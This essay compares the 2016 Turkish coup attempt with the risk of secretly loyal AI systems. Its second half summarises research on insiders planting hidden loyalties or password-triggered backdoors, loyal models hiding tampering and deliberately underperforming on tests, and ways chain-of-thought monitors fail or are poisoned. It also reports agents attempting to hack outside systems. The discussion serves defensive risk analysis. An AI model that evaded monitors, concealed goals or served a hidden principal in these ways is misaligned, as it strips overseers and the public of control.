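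In 2007 the police began to investigate Ergenekon, an alleged secret network of nationalists planning murders and a coup. A second case, Sledgehammer (*Balyoz* in Turkish), began in 2010 and concerned a coup that officers had supposedly plotted at a seminar in 2003. According to Friedman, Gülenists fabricated and planted the evidence, brought the prosecutions, sat as judges, and whipped up support in the press. The AKP backed them throughout. By 2013 the courts had convicted more than 500 people, many of them senior officers, and at one point 15 per cent of Turkey's generals and admirals were in jail.

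Each imprisoned general left a post to fill, and the officer promoted into it left a vacancy below. Butler and Friedman add that followers of Gülen had first sought posts in intelligence and personnel, which gave them a say in promotions. One officer they mention, Colonel Muharrem Köse, signed off on some of the evidence in a third case, from 2011, in which prosecutors accused admirals of running a prostitution and blackmail ring. The courts later cleared all the suspects. After the coup attempt, some people in the security forces named Köse as its mastermind.

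According to Cizre, about half of the brigadier generals and rear admirals whom the government purged in 2016 had reached those ranks after the Ergenekon and Sledgehammer cases. This suggests that the cases helped the movement's followers rise, but doesn't prove it, because the vacancies helped everyone promoted in those years, whatever their beliefs, and the government chose whom to purge. Many of the officers it accuses also won their promotions in 2014 and 2015, when Erdoğan had already turned against the movement and generals he had chosen ran the army. Either the followers hid their loyalty so well that a hostile government promoted them, or some of those officers were not followers.

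Turkey's courts acquitted the Sledgehammer defendants in 2015 and overturned the Ergenekon convictions in 2016. By then Erdoğan was saying that the Gülenists had duped him. Evidence really had been forged, but the judges had ruled as the government wanted both times, so their later rulings on the coup deserve some caution.

### From allies to enemies

In early 2012, prosecutors close to the movement summoned Hakan Fidan, head of the national intelligence organisation, MİT, for questioning. Fidan had been holding secret peace talks on Erdoğan's behalf with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, and the movement opposed the talks. Erdoğan convened parliament at midnight to pass a law requiring prosecutors to get the prime minister's permission first.

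The next year Gülen criticised how the government had handled the protests at Istanbul's Gezi Park. That October the government proposed closing the private schools that prepared pupils for university entrance exams. These schools gave the movement money and young recruits, so it had good reason to see the proposal as an attack. In December 2013 prosecutors and police opened a corruption investigation into Erdoğan's family and ministers. Recordings then appeared on YouTube in which voices identified as those of Erdoğan and his son discussed how to hide large sums of money. Erdoğan admitted that somebody had tapped his phone but called the recordings a montage.

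Scholars disagree about why the allies fell out. The explanation that best fits the timing is that they had run out of common enemies. Hakan Yavuz, whom Kardas and Balci quote, compares them to two chefs who had cleared the kitchen of rivals and found it too small for both. Writers friendly to the movement blame Erdoğan's turn towards authoritarian rule, but as Kardas and Balci object, this ignores the movement's own role in the split. The movement's prosecutors had targeted Fidan before most of that turn took place.

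Erdoğan began purging the police and courts in the winter of 2013–2014, Turkey listed the movement as a terrorist organisation in May 2016, and the army was next to be purged. In March 2016 Oda TV, a nationalist news site whose reporters Gülenist prosecutors had once gone after, wrote that the movement would have to act before the Supreme Military Council met in August. Officers who expected to lose their careers there, and possibly their freedom, had a motive to strike first whether or not Gülen told them to.

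### The night of 15 July

At 2:45 p.m. an army major, identified in official accounts only as O.K., warned of a coming coup. Fidan and General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, discussed the tip. Stein (2017), in *Take to the Streets*, calls the hours that followed the "missing" part of the story because a year later nobody had given a reliable account of them. Akar testified that he took the warning seriously but did not consider a coup a serious possibility. He sent a senior general to investigate and had the airspace closed at about seven. He did not confine the troops to barracks, and people have argued about that ever since.

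According to the official account, the plotters planned to start at three in the morning but panicked when they learned of the leak and began hours early. Akar's order to close the airspace may have prompted them. Stein thinks the early start could explain why parts of the operation were precise and others haphazard. It also meant that they tried to seize Istanbul on a Friday evening in July, when people were still awake and the streets were full.

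At nine o'clock General Mehmet Dişli, whose brother sat in parliament for the AKP, knocked on Akar's door and told him that a coup had begun. In the account that opens The New Yorker's *Turkey's Thirty-Year Coup* (2016), Akar asked, "What the hell are you saying?" According to the usual account, Akar refused to join, and his aide Levent Türkkan choked him with a belt. Soldiers then took Akar by helicopter to Akıncı air base, the plotters' headquarters.

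At 9:15 the plotters in Istanbul set up a WhatsApp group, and just before ten their trucks blocked the first Bosphorus bridge. F-16s flew low over Ankara. Other units took the airports and the state broadcaster, TRT. At TRT they issued a statement in the name of a "Peace at Home Council", a name taken from a saying of Atatürk's. Three teams of special forces set out by helicopter for Marmaris, the resort where Erdoğan was on holiday, but he had left before they arrived. He has given different times for when he learned of the coup, including four in the afternoon and eight in the evening.

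The plotters had 8,651 soldiers, 35 fighter jets, 37 helicopters, 246 tanks and three ships, according to Kardas and Balci. But the government put those soldiers at 1.5 per cent of the armed forces, too few to hold two large cities. The plotters seem to have known they needed more men. Transport planes took off for Malatya in the east, where they were to pick up as many as 5,000 gendarmes, reportedly using a forged order, and fly them to Ankara. The gendarmes would have held government buildings there without knowing they were helping a coup.

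General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, noticed from about half past nine that orders from the general staff building broke the usual protocol. He could not reach Akar, so he contacted Erdoğan and told him to fly to Istanbul, where Dündar's troops could protect him. During the flight, an F-16 flown by a plotter apparently locked its missiles onto the president's plane. The pilot did not fire because he mistook the plane for a Turkish Airlines flight.

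The plotters had not shut down private television, the internet or the phone networks. At about half past midnight Erdoğan, looking frightened, appeared on CNN Türk by video call, on a phone that the journalist Hande Fırat held up to the camera, and asked people to take to the streets. Many were already outside, and Akın Ünver and Hassan Alassad, whom Stein cites, found that the first protesters had gone out well before the call. Prayers from mosque loudspeakers brought out more people.

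Some police units had pledged allegiance to the plotters because they thought they had no choice, but changed sides when they saw the crowds. The plotters responded by ordering their pilots to use force. Jets bombed parliament, helicopters fired on MİT's headquarters, and soldiers on the bridge shot into the crowd. By dawn the soldiers were surrendering and Akar was free. Stein counts 248 civilians and 24 plotters among the dead. By July 2026 the official toll was 253 killed and more than 2,700 injured (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye marks 10th anniversary of 2016 coup attempt*, 2026).

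Starting early had helped Seddik capture the army's commanders in Cairo. Turkey's plotters also started early, but they failed to detain the commander of the First Army or cut off the president's phone.

### Who gave the orders

The coup attempt was real. Soldiers and pilots killed people on camera, and researchers have reconstructed their movements from a captured phone and flight-tracking data. Followers of Gülen almost certainly took part, since some have admitted it. The dispute is over whether Gülen or his organisation directed the coup, and who else was involved.

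The government's best evidence is the presence of civilians at the Akıncı base. Yıldıray Oğur, a columnist who rejects the idea that the coup was staged, counts four, all with a past in the movement's institutions. Cameras recorded one of them, Kemal Batmaz, in the base's corridors that night. Another, Adil Öksüz, was a university theology teacher who spoke no English but flew to New York repeatedly in 2015 and 2016. Footage shows him and his family sitting with Gülen. Oğur points out in *10 yıl sonra 15 Temmuz* (2026) that Öksüz and Batmaz flew from New York to Istanbul on the same plane two days before the coup. Police caught Öksüz near the base, but a judge released him and he disappeared. Followers of Gülen have since called him an MİT agent, which might explain his release but would not explain why Batmaz was on his flight.

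Haşim Tekineş (2026), who defends the opposite view, accepts in *Ten Years Later* that police arrested four civilian Gülenists near the base, and asks why they were there and why a court released one of them. Their presence makes it hard to believe that the movement's organisers knew nothing of the plot, but it does not show what, if anything, Gülen said to Öksüz in Pennsylvania about a coup.

The most direct claim linking Gülen himself to the coup attempt rests on Akar's testimony alone. Akar testified that one of his captors, General Hakan Evrim, offered to put him on the phone to Gülen. Butler and Friedman find this odd, because the movement's leaders had reportedly switched to encrypted messaging long before. Akar also needed to show that he had been a prisoner and not an accomplice.

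Türkkan, the aide with the belt, confessed that he was a Gülenist and that the movement was behind the coup. Photographs suggest that his interrogators had tortured him, and Butler and Friedman give the confession no weight. Many other officers withdrew their statements when their trials began in 2017, saying they had made them under torture or threats to their families.

Butler and Friedman put more trust in a list drawn up before the coup. Officers targeted in the Sledgehammer case had secretly compiled it, naming colleagues they believed to be Gülenists. The list strongly predicted who joined the coup, and it included 23 of the generals and admirals in custody, roughly a fifth of the total. The officers who compiled it hated the movement, but they could not have known who would take part. Butler and Friedman do not report how many names it contained, so readers cannot work out how much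 better than chance it did. They also allow that the listed officers who joined the coup may have done so out of resentment of the AKP rather than on orders. A few men on the list opposed the coup from its early hours.

Gülen condemned the coup attempt the next day and denied any part in it, though he conceded that his sympathisers might have been involved. He died in the United States in 2024, and his movement still denies the charge. *The Failed Military Coup in Turkey* (2020), a pamphlet from the Alliance for Shared Values, an organisation close to the movement, emphasises that Erdoğan blamed the movement within hours, before details had emerged, and that he called the coup "a gift from God". The speed of the accusation proves little, because Erdoğan had been purging the movement for more than two years and would have suspected it first, rightly or wrongly. The fact that he benefited from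 the coup attempt also doesn't show that he arranged it.

Turkey did not persuade foreign governments of Gülen's guilt. In March 2017 Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, told Der Spiegel that Turkey had tried to convince his agency at every level and had failed, VOA reported. In the same interview, part of which the novelist Arnon Grunberg reproduced on his website, Kahl also rejected the theory that the state had staged the coup. He said officers had acted because they expected a purge. Ankara summoned the German chargé d'affaires and replied that the testimonies, the plotters' communications and the captured civilians were solid evidence.

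*The UK's relations with Turkey* (2017), a report by the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, appeared a week later. The committee accepted that some individual Gülenists had taken part, but described the evidence as "mostly anecdotal or circumstantial" and as inconclusive about the organisation and its leaders. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an exile outlet, quotes this passage in *British Parliament’s Foreign Affairs Committee* under a headline saying that Gülen was not responsible, which goes further than the committee did. The committee had no access to the Turkish case files, and most of the trials had barely begun.

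### A coalition, or the general himself

The committee also thought that Kemalists, other opponents of the AKP and self-interested officers had probably joined in. Cizre reports a similar theory from analysts who studied the backgrounds of the accused generals. They found a dominant group loyal to Gülen, a second that wavered, and a third that joined at the last minute. Stein notes that some officers freely admitted taking part but rejected the label "Gülenist" and saw themselves as defending Atatürk's republic. Men who have already confessed to a coup gain little by lying about their religious connections, although the government treats membership of the movement as a separate crime.

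Yavuz doubts that secular officers would have worked with Gülenists, because their ideologies were so far apart, but Egypt's Free Officers included both Islamists and communists. The size of the coalition is much harder to establish. Stein infers from the purge that at least a third of Turkey's generals and admirals took up arms, but dismissal is poor evidence of guilt because, as Butler and Friedman observe, the government also expelled officers who had neither joined the coup nor been suspected of being Gülenists. Official figures for the number of top officers involved also vary, with Stein giving 120 out of 358 and Kardas and Balci giving 171.

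The prosecutors' claim that Akın Öztürk, a former air force commander, was the coup's military leader is also contested. Öztürk maintains that he was at Akıncı trying to stop the coup. Butler and Friedman say he is not believed to be a Gülenist, and a United Nations working group on arbitrary detention found "no reasonable suspicion" that he was involved.

Many defendants instead blame Akar, saying that they were following his orders, and an adviser testified that Akar had asked him to draft a coup plan. Tekineş adds that the officers in the key roles were Akar's own men, and that camera footage shows him free and in command. Akar testified in a closed session and never faced the defendants in court. Erdoğan later made him defence minister. But the defendants have an obvious reason to blame Akar, because an officer who can show that he obeyed his lawful commander has a defence. Tekineş notes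 that they spoke more boldly after Akar fell from favour in 2023. They may have been less afraid by then, or accusing him may have become less risky.

Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking the Narrative of Turkey’s July 15 Events* (2025) makes the boldest version of this argument, presenting the whole night as an intelligence operation disguised as a coup. That account would have to explain why attack helicopters fired on MİT's headquarters and why the defenders fired back with anti-aircraft missiles. Oğur objects that nobody has produced any concrete evidence for it in ten years. A weaker claim, that the government learned of the plot in the afternoon and let it go ahead, is harder to dismiss while the missing hours remain unexplained.

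Turkish courts had finished all 289 coup trials at first instance by May 2022, according to Verfassungsblog's *Penning a New Narrative of Turkey as a Military Nation* (2022). Noon Post's *July 15* (2026) reports that the rulings have settled much of the responsibility for planning and carrying out the coup attempt, though higher courts have sent some cases back and others remain open because of appeals and fugitive defendants. The verdicts are most convincing on what individual soldiers did, which footage and message logs document. The case about who led the coup attempt is weaker because it relies on Akar's account and on statements that defendants have withdrawn.

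Even writers on the government's side now distinguish the movement's secret core from its ordinary members. Yayla (2026), in *July 15, Ten Years On*, published by the pro-government think tank SETA, argues that people who helped with the schools or charities did not become part of the plot just by helping. Oğur reports that the movement's members, after years of total denial, now say someone tricked their people into taking part, and so concede that their people were there.

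Most likely, a hidden group of Gülen's followers formed the core of the coup and was in contact with civilian organisers, while other officers joined for their own reasons. No one has proven whether Gülen ordered the coup, approved it or heard about it too late to stop it. Investigators had thousands of suspects, ten years and the power to compel testimony, but could not show beyond dispute whom the officers were serving. Anyone who finds a planted loyalty in an AI model may have the same difficulty.

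## The view that AI loyalties would be more dangerous than human conspiracies

The case that secretly loyal AI would be more dangerous than disloyal officers starts from human plotters' need for other people. Nasser spent the last evening before his coup going from house to house, persuading his own officers that it would succeed. Turkey's plotters had so few soldiers that they tried to bring in up to 5,000 gendarmes, reportedly with a forged order. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems could do the same jobs and never refuse, if their builders had arranged it.

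The AI they have in mind is far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and AI research, and it could control robots that fully replace soldiers. They argue that one person with such systems could take over a country.

### From the company to the army

The plot begins when an insider at an AI company tells the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. These systems must already do nearly all the work of building new models, because a human engineer given the same instruction could refuse or tell someone. They must also be willing to comply. In one of the report's scenarios, some engineers want ethical constraints on the AI that will replace them, but managers say this would harm productivity and settle for a rule that it must follow any legal instruction.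 An instruction to plant a secret loyalty could be legal, in which case the AI would have to follow it.

The loyal model helps build its successor and plants the same loyalty in it. Davidson and colleagues expect this to be much easier than planting the first loyalty. Other models in the company might notice the original tampering and oppose it, but once loyal models do the development work, those models can help hide their own tampering. People could still catch them, so the argument assumes that people have mostly stopped checking.

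Compromised systems then have to reach the government and the armed forces. Military competition could push autonomous weapons into service quickly, with less vetting in a crisis. The AI company could compromise these weapons without making them. If its models are much better than anyone else's, defence contractors will need them to stay competitive, and the models could plant loyalties or hidden flaws in whatever they help design. This part of the argument assumes that one company has a large lead, since an army with several equally good suppliers would be only partly compromised.

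Finally, the loyal systems act together, and a small number may be enough. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of military systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the coup. Sadat's broadcast from Cairo fits this theory well. The theory applies less easily to machines, whose response would depend on their design. If the other 90 per cent had instructions to defend the elected government, the loyal 10 per cent would have to fight.

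Davidson and colleagues illustrate the whole sequence with an imaginary Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a single American AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems make every future system secretly loyal to him, and no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. He did not set out to rule the country, and Davidson and colleagues consider this kind of gradual slide more plausible than a plan to seize power from the start.

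Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought, the research institute where he works, adds routes that use a password. In one, an insider slips the password into the company's code or its models' standing instructions. Each copy that reads the password becomes loyal and passes it to the copies it works with, until most of them have it. In another, the password only removes a model's safety restrictions, and the insider uses the unrestricted model to plant a loyalty in a later one. The same password could also disable the models that monitor for tampering. Davidson considers this second attack much less worrying than a hidden loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

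The easiest route may be for an insider to skip data poisoning and replace the model a company has audited with one he has fine-tuned himself. Davidson suspected in January that the leading companies could not reliably prevent such a swap.

### No recruits and no second thoughts

A human faction has to approach its members one at a time, and any approach can fail. Usman Fawzi guessed Major Labib's identity on the way home from their first meeting and never went to another. With AI, one training run could produce an entire loyal workforce. Davidson and colleagues contrast human staff, whose allegiance a leader must earn and maintain, with an AI workforce that someone could make "unwaveringly loyal".

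They also estimate how large that force could be. By 2030 the biggest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, those chips could run between one million and ten billion copies around the clock. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but even its lower end is far larger than the 3,000 soldiers said to have taken Cairo.

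People who join a conspiracy can also change their minds. Nasser and Mohieldin swore total obedience to El-Banna and then drifted away, and in Turkey some police units abandoned the plotters when they saw the crowds. Opposition can even undo a successful coup. On AXRP, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Nasser had to defeat his allies Naguib and Mohieldin in 1954. A ruler with enough capable AI could replace people who stopped cooperating, including the allies who had helped him win, and might not need such allies at all.

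This argument assumes that AI systems would be "unwaveringly" loyal, but the report offers no evidence that they would be. Training would have to produce exactly the loyalty the principal wanted, and that loyalty would have to survive later training, which experiments have only begun to test.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that an executive whose model can hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that it is also hiding something from him. Davidson replied that the company could train the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping for itself better tests that the model had never learned to beat. He conceded that an executive who seriously feared hidden goals would hesitate to deploy the model in the army, but he expects companies not to worry enough. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup with AI that only seemed loyal could still succeed for a while, until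 the AI seized power for itself.

The people looking for disloyalty would also be at a disadvantage. When Turkey's army looked for Gülen's followers, both sides were human officers with similar training. An AI company might have much better AI than the auditors who inspect it. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research. An auditor whose tools were four months behind could then face a gap as large as the three-year one between GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, and ChatGPT.

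A company could also refuse to show auditors its training data or a model's internal workings, citing safety, national security or trade secrets. Davidson and colleagues expect methods for detecting loyalties to improve along with methods for hiding them, but worry that the auditors won't have the best ones. They do not say that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

### Why an executive, and why the army may test too late

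A president needs secret loyalties in AI less than the head of an AI company does. A president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and might win that argument in court. The head of an AI company has no lawful claim to command an army, so he would have to hide what he was doing.

An executive who gave an AI system a secret loyalty would also be unusually well placed to hide it. Davidson and colleagues think he could insist on using the best models without monitoring, arguing that monitoring slowed him down or created legal risks. He could direct extra computing power to his own projects and, as AI took over the research, dismiss the employees most likely to notice. When they wrote, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities. Davidson told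 AXRP that chief executives face few effective checks in practice. As an example of the temptation, he accused Elon Musk of altering Grok's instructions to promote political views that Musk likes.

Other insiders could do it too. Davidson thinks the staff who give a model its final training would be well placed, especially if they could read the code for another team's tests and train the model to pass them. The report also considers government officials and foreign states, and says that major powers probably have agents inside each other's leading AI projects. But it makes no claim about how many people in any of these positions would want to seize power. It makes a strong case that executives would have the opportunity, but says almost nothing about their motives.

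A defence ministry that tests its AI carefully before buying may still be too late if the tampering happens inside the company. The loyalty could have entered several model generations earlier, and loyal systems inside the company could have worked hard to prepare the product for the ministry's tests. The ministry might also have nobody else to ask for help, because a company that is far ahead could be both the army's main supplier and the only organisation with enough expertise to examine what it supplies.

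### The authors' own doubts

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be "very difficult" to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Researchers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. In a January note for Forethought, Davidson writes that a black-box audit could probably catch a secret loyalty today, and that these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. He calls the note rough and says he is less confident in its conclusions.

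On the AXRP podcast, Davidson also described some practical obstacles to keeping an AI's loyalty secret. If someone has kept a copy of the weights, researchers could invent a better test five years later and find a loyalty that passes every test now. The plotter would also have to destroy the training records. A future army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than one model copied into identical robots, and contractors and wary military security staff would review them. Davidson said it might be impossible to keep secret control over something so complicated.

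Filan also asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10 per cent, by any route, and called the number "very made up". He explained it as two uncertain steps of about 40 per cent each, though these multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher because a president and a company offer separate routes. The estimate is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is too rough to use in a calculation.

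### How much AI research AI now does

The argument depends on AI systems doing nearly all AI research with few people watching. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection is based on only six months of growth.

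OpenAI reports similar progress in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI runs 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every human working day in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading this as a threefold speed-up, because the figure measures running time rather than useful results.

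In November, OpenAI's AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did best at checking on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. An executive who wanted AI to plant a loyalty without human help would need it to be reliable across the whole process, including the parts where it still usually fails.

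The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate came from an index of benchmark scores, which showed improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

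Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the filing and argues from METR's findings that the company has already met it.

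Faster research does not by itself make a secret loyalty easier to plant, because a company could double its pace while people still reviewed every important change. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model. The assumption of nearly full automation was therefore false in late 2026, though it could become true within a year or two if the companies' trends and plans hold. It is harder to predict how much people will still check by then, since that depends on what the companies choose and what governments require.

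The assumption that auditors will lack access already has some support. Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of internal data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR was measuring the pace of research, which can largely be done with benchmark scores and interviews, but an auditor looking for a planted loyalty would have to examine the unreleased models themselves.

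## The view that AI loyalties are easier to stop

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), the researcher Dave Banerjee argues that secretly loyal AIs would be easier to stop than human infiltrators. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, see an AI workforce as a faction without the weaknesses of human plotters. Banerjee still expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years.

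### Watching a spy think

A human sleeper agent can size up a situation, guess the consequences and choose the least conspicuous way to do harm without saying or writing a word. He can also talk privately to fellow plotters, keep notes and leave messages in hiding places. Egypt's Free Officers whispered their plans to one another, and the older follower in Nokta's story told Turkish cadets to pray only with their eyes.

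A developer can monitor and restrict an AI model in ways that no army can monitor and restrict its officers. Many models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. The developer can have people or other AI systems read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of a hidden aim. Banerjee asks readers to imagine a sleeper agent permanently hooked up to an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, while a team of humans and AIs watches his thoughts for anything suspicious. The developer can also design the model's surroundings so that it has nowhere to keep private notes and no way to message other AI agents unobserved.

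The comparison makes monitoring sound more complete than it is. A model does much of its work in calculations that never appear in the text, so the text is an incomplete record of its thinking. The text reveals most when the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of models solving school mathematics, reviews research that found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning, and that most leading models are fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor.

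Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by accident. According to the same review, models penalised for bad reasoning in training can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Models fine-tuned only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring failed in models with up to 31 billion parameters, even where the model needed to write its reasoning down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work, including that complex reasoning must happen in text. A new kind of model that reasoned in internal numbers instead of words would not meet that condition.

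Monitoring also works better against some loyalties than others. A broadly loyal model has to judge, case by case, whether helping its principal is worth the risk. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that this deliberation could leave traces even when the model decides not to act, such as a remark that some action would help the principal but is too risky. A model with a simple backdoor has nothing to deliberate about, so its reasoning may look normal.

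Banerjee admits that smarter AIs will be harder to monitor, and that a superintelligent one could perhaps evade any monitoring. This is a large concession, because the coup that Davidson and colleagues describe needs AI that outperforms the best human experts. But Banerjee expects an attacker to act earlier, once AI can do AI research well enough to build the loyalty into its successors. If models at that stage still reason in text, monitoring could stop the attack before the loyalty reaches systems that nobody can monitor.

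That would require companies to use the powers they have. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. Automated monitors handle most of the rest. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitoring is therefore mostly AI watching AI. These figures don't show that it fails, since automated monitors can read far more than any counter-intelligence officer, but an attacker inside the company could tamper with the monitor too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor in an AI safety filter.

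Some agents have evidently had access to outside systems too, since Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies.

### Planted motives and accidental ones

The EEG argument is the only part of Banerjee's case that compares AI with people. He also gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model picks up goals its developers did not intend during training. Those reasons do not settle whether a disloyal AI would be easier to stop than a conspiracy of officers.

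*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* classifies hidden motives by whether someone planted them and whether they serve a particular principal. An employee who tampers with training data to make a model loyal to himself plants a loyalty, while an extremist who poisons public data might plant an ideology. A badly designed training reward could also, by accident, make a model loyal to the company's chief executive or give it a drive to preserve itself, which serves nobody else.

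According to the essay, most planted motives are likely to be loyalties, and most accidental ones are likely to be something else. Few people both hold an extreme ideology and have access to a company's training process, whereas self-interested employees already work there.

### Banerjee's five reasons

An attacker needs a method to plant a loyalty, and defenders with as much skill and computing power could try the same method on a test model, study the marks it leaves and look for those marks in other models. They have no such method to copy when a goal arises by accident. Banerjee adds that an attacker will often want to check that the loyalty has taken hold, which requires a way of detecting it that defenders might also find. He calls this a weak claim because he argues only that a planting method could come with a means of detection, not that it probably will. The argument also assumes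 that the two sides are evenly matched, which would not be true of a company far ahead of its auditors.

Banerjee also thinks defenders can monitor what people ask AIs to do. Planting a loyalty will probably be too difficult for one person, so he expects the attacker to give the job to automated AI researchers, which would need fairly plain and specific instructions. Reading those instructions is much easier than following the work of AIs that may be cleverer than the reader. However, Banerjee says senior executives, who are among the attackers who worry him most, can bypass monitoring. Monitoring would also miss an outsider who poisons public data. And once a loyal model is building its successors, the attacker doesn't need to send any more incriminating instructions.

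A loyalty planted at one company probably won't exist at another, because the same principal would have to infiltrate both. Accidental misalignment, however, could affect every company at once if the underlying problem is too hard for all of them. To guard against secret loyalties, a government could buy models from several companies and have them check one another's work. Banerjee says this could fail if one attacker compromised every company, or if one company pulled so far ahead that no rival's model could check its work. He thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead.

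Biases planted in one company's model may also spread to another's. Kwon describes an experiment in which researchers told a Google model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer ordinary questions. They removed every overt reference to the country from its answers, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on what was left, and GPT-4.1 became pro-British too. A fondness for Britain is much less than a strategy for serving it, but the result weakens the assumption that tampering at one company affects only that company's models.

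Catching a planted loyalty can also stop the attacker from trying again. The company can fire him, prosecutors can charge him, and other AI companies can bar him. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence that the problem won't return. Removing an accidental goal gives much less assurance, because the next training run may produce another for the same reasons. Banerjee acknowledges that foreign states are harder to expel or prosecute.

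This argument depends on tracing the loyalty to a person in a way that others accept. Turkey's prosecutors and courts hold Gülen and his network responsible for the coup attempt, but he denied it, and who directed the attempt is still disputed ten years later. Accidental loyalties could make tracing even harder. If they turn out to be common, an employee to whom a model is loyal can say that the model picked up the loyalty by accident, much as xAI explained Grok's interest in Musk's views.

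Banerjee's last reason is that few principals are worth worrying about. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials in rival and allied states and the heads of AI companies. The total rises to between 500 and 2,000 if he includes every insider with access to training systems. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them, but nobody can list every goal that a model might acquire by accident. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also argues that defenders can take advantage of the fact that a secret loyalty needs a specific principal.

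Kwon agrees that the list is finite but warns that each check requires many varied situations, because auditors have to tell favouritism from chance. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, knowing the principal helped the auditors, but detection rates stayed low. Turkey's army had the opposite problem, since it had suspected a particular leader since 1986 but struggled to work out which officers followed him.

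### What an attacker has to get past

An accidental goal arises within the training process, but an attacker has to introduce a loyalty from outside by changing the data, grades, instructions or weights. The developer controls those entry points, according to the essay on hidden motives. The developer can require several people to approve each change, and tampering that gets through may leave a trail in logs and data. Kwon suggests that defenders can also concentrate on the systems that train a model's successor, because a loyal model can help its principal in many ways but can't pass on its loyalty without touching those systems. A loyal model may also need a way to recognise its principal, whom defenders could impersonate.

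Penalties can deter an attacker because he has money, a career and his freedom to lose. Banerjee and Aarne expect employees to face prosecution and states to face diplomatic consequences or retaliation. They note that American espionage law clearly covers insiders who work for foreign governments, but as far as they know, nobody has tested in court whether computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. Fear of punishment can also make people who are already committed act sooner. The Free Officers brought their coup forward because they expected a purge, and the same fear may have driven Turkey's plotters.

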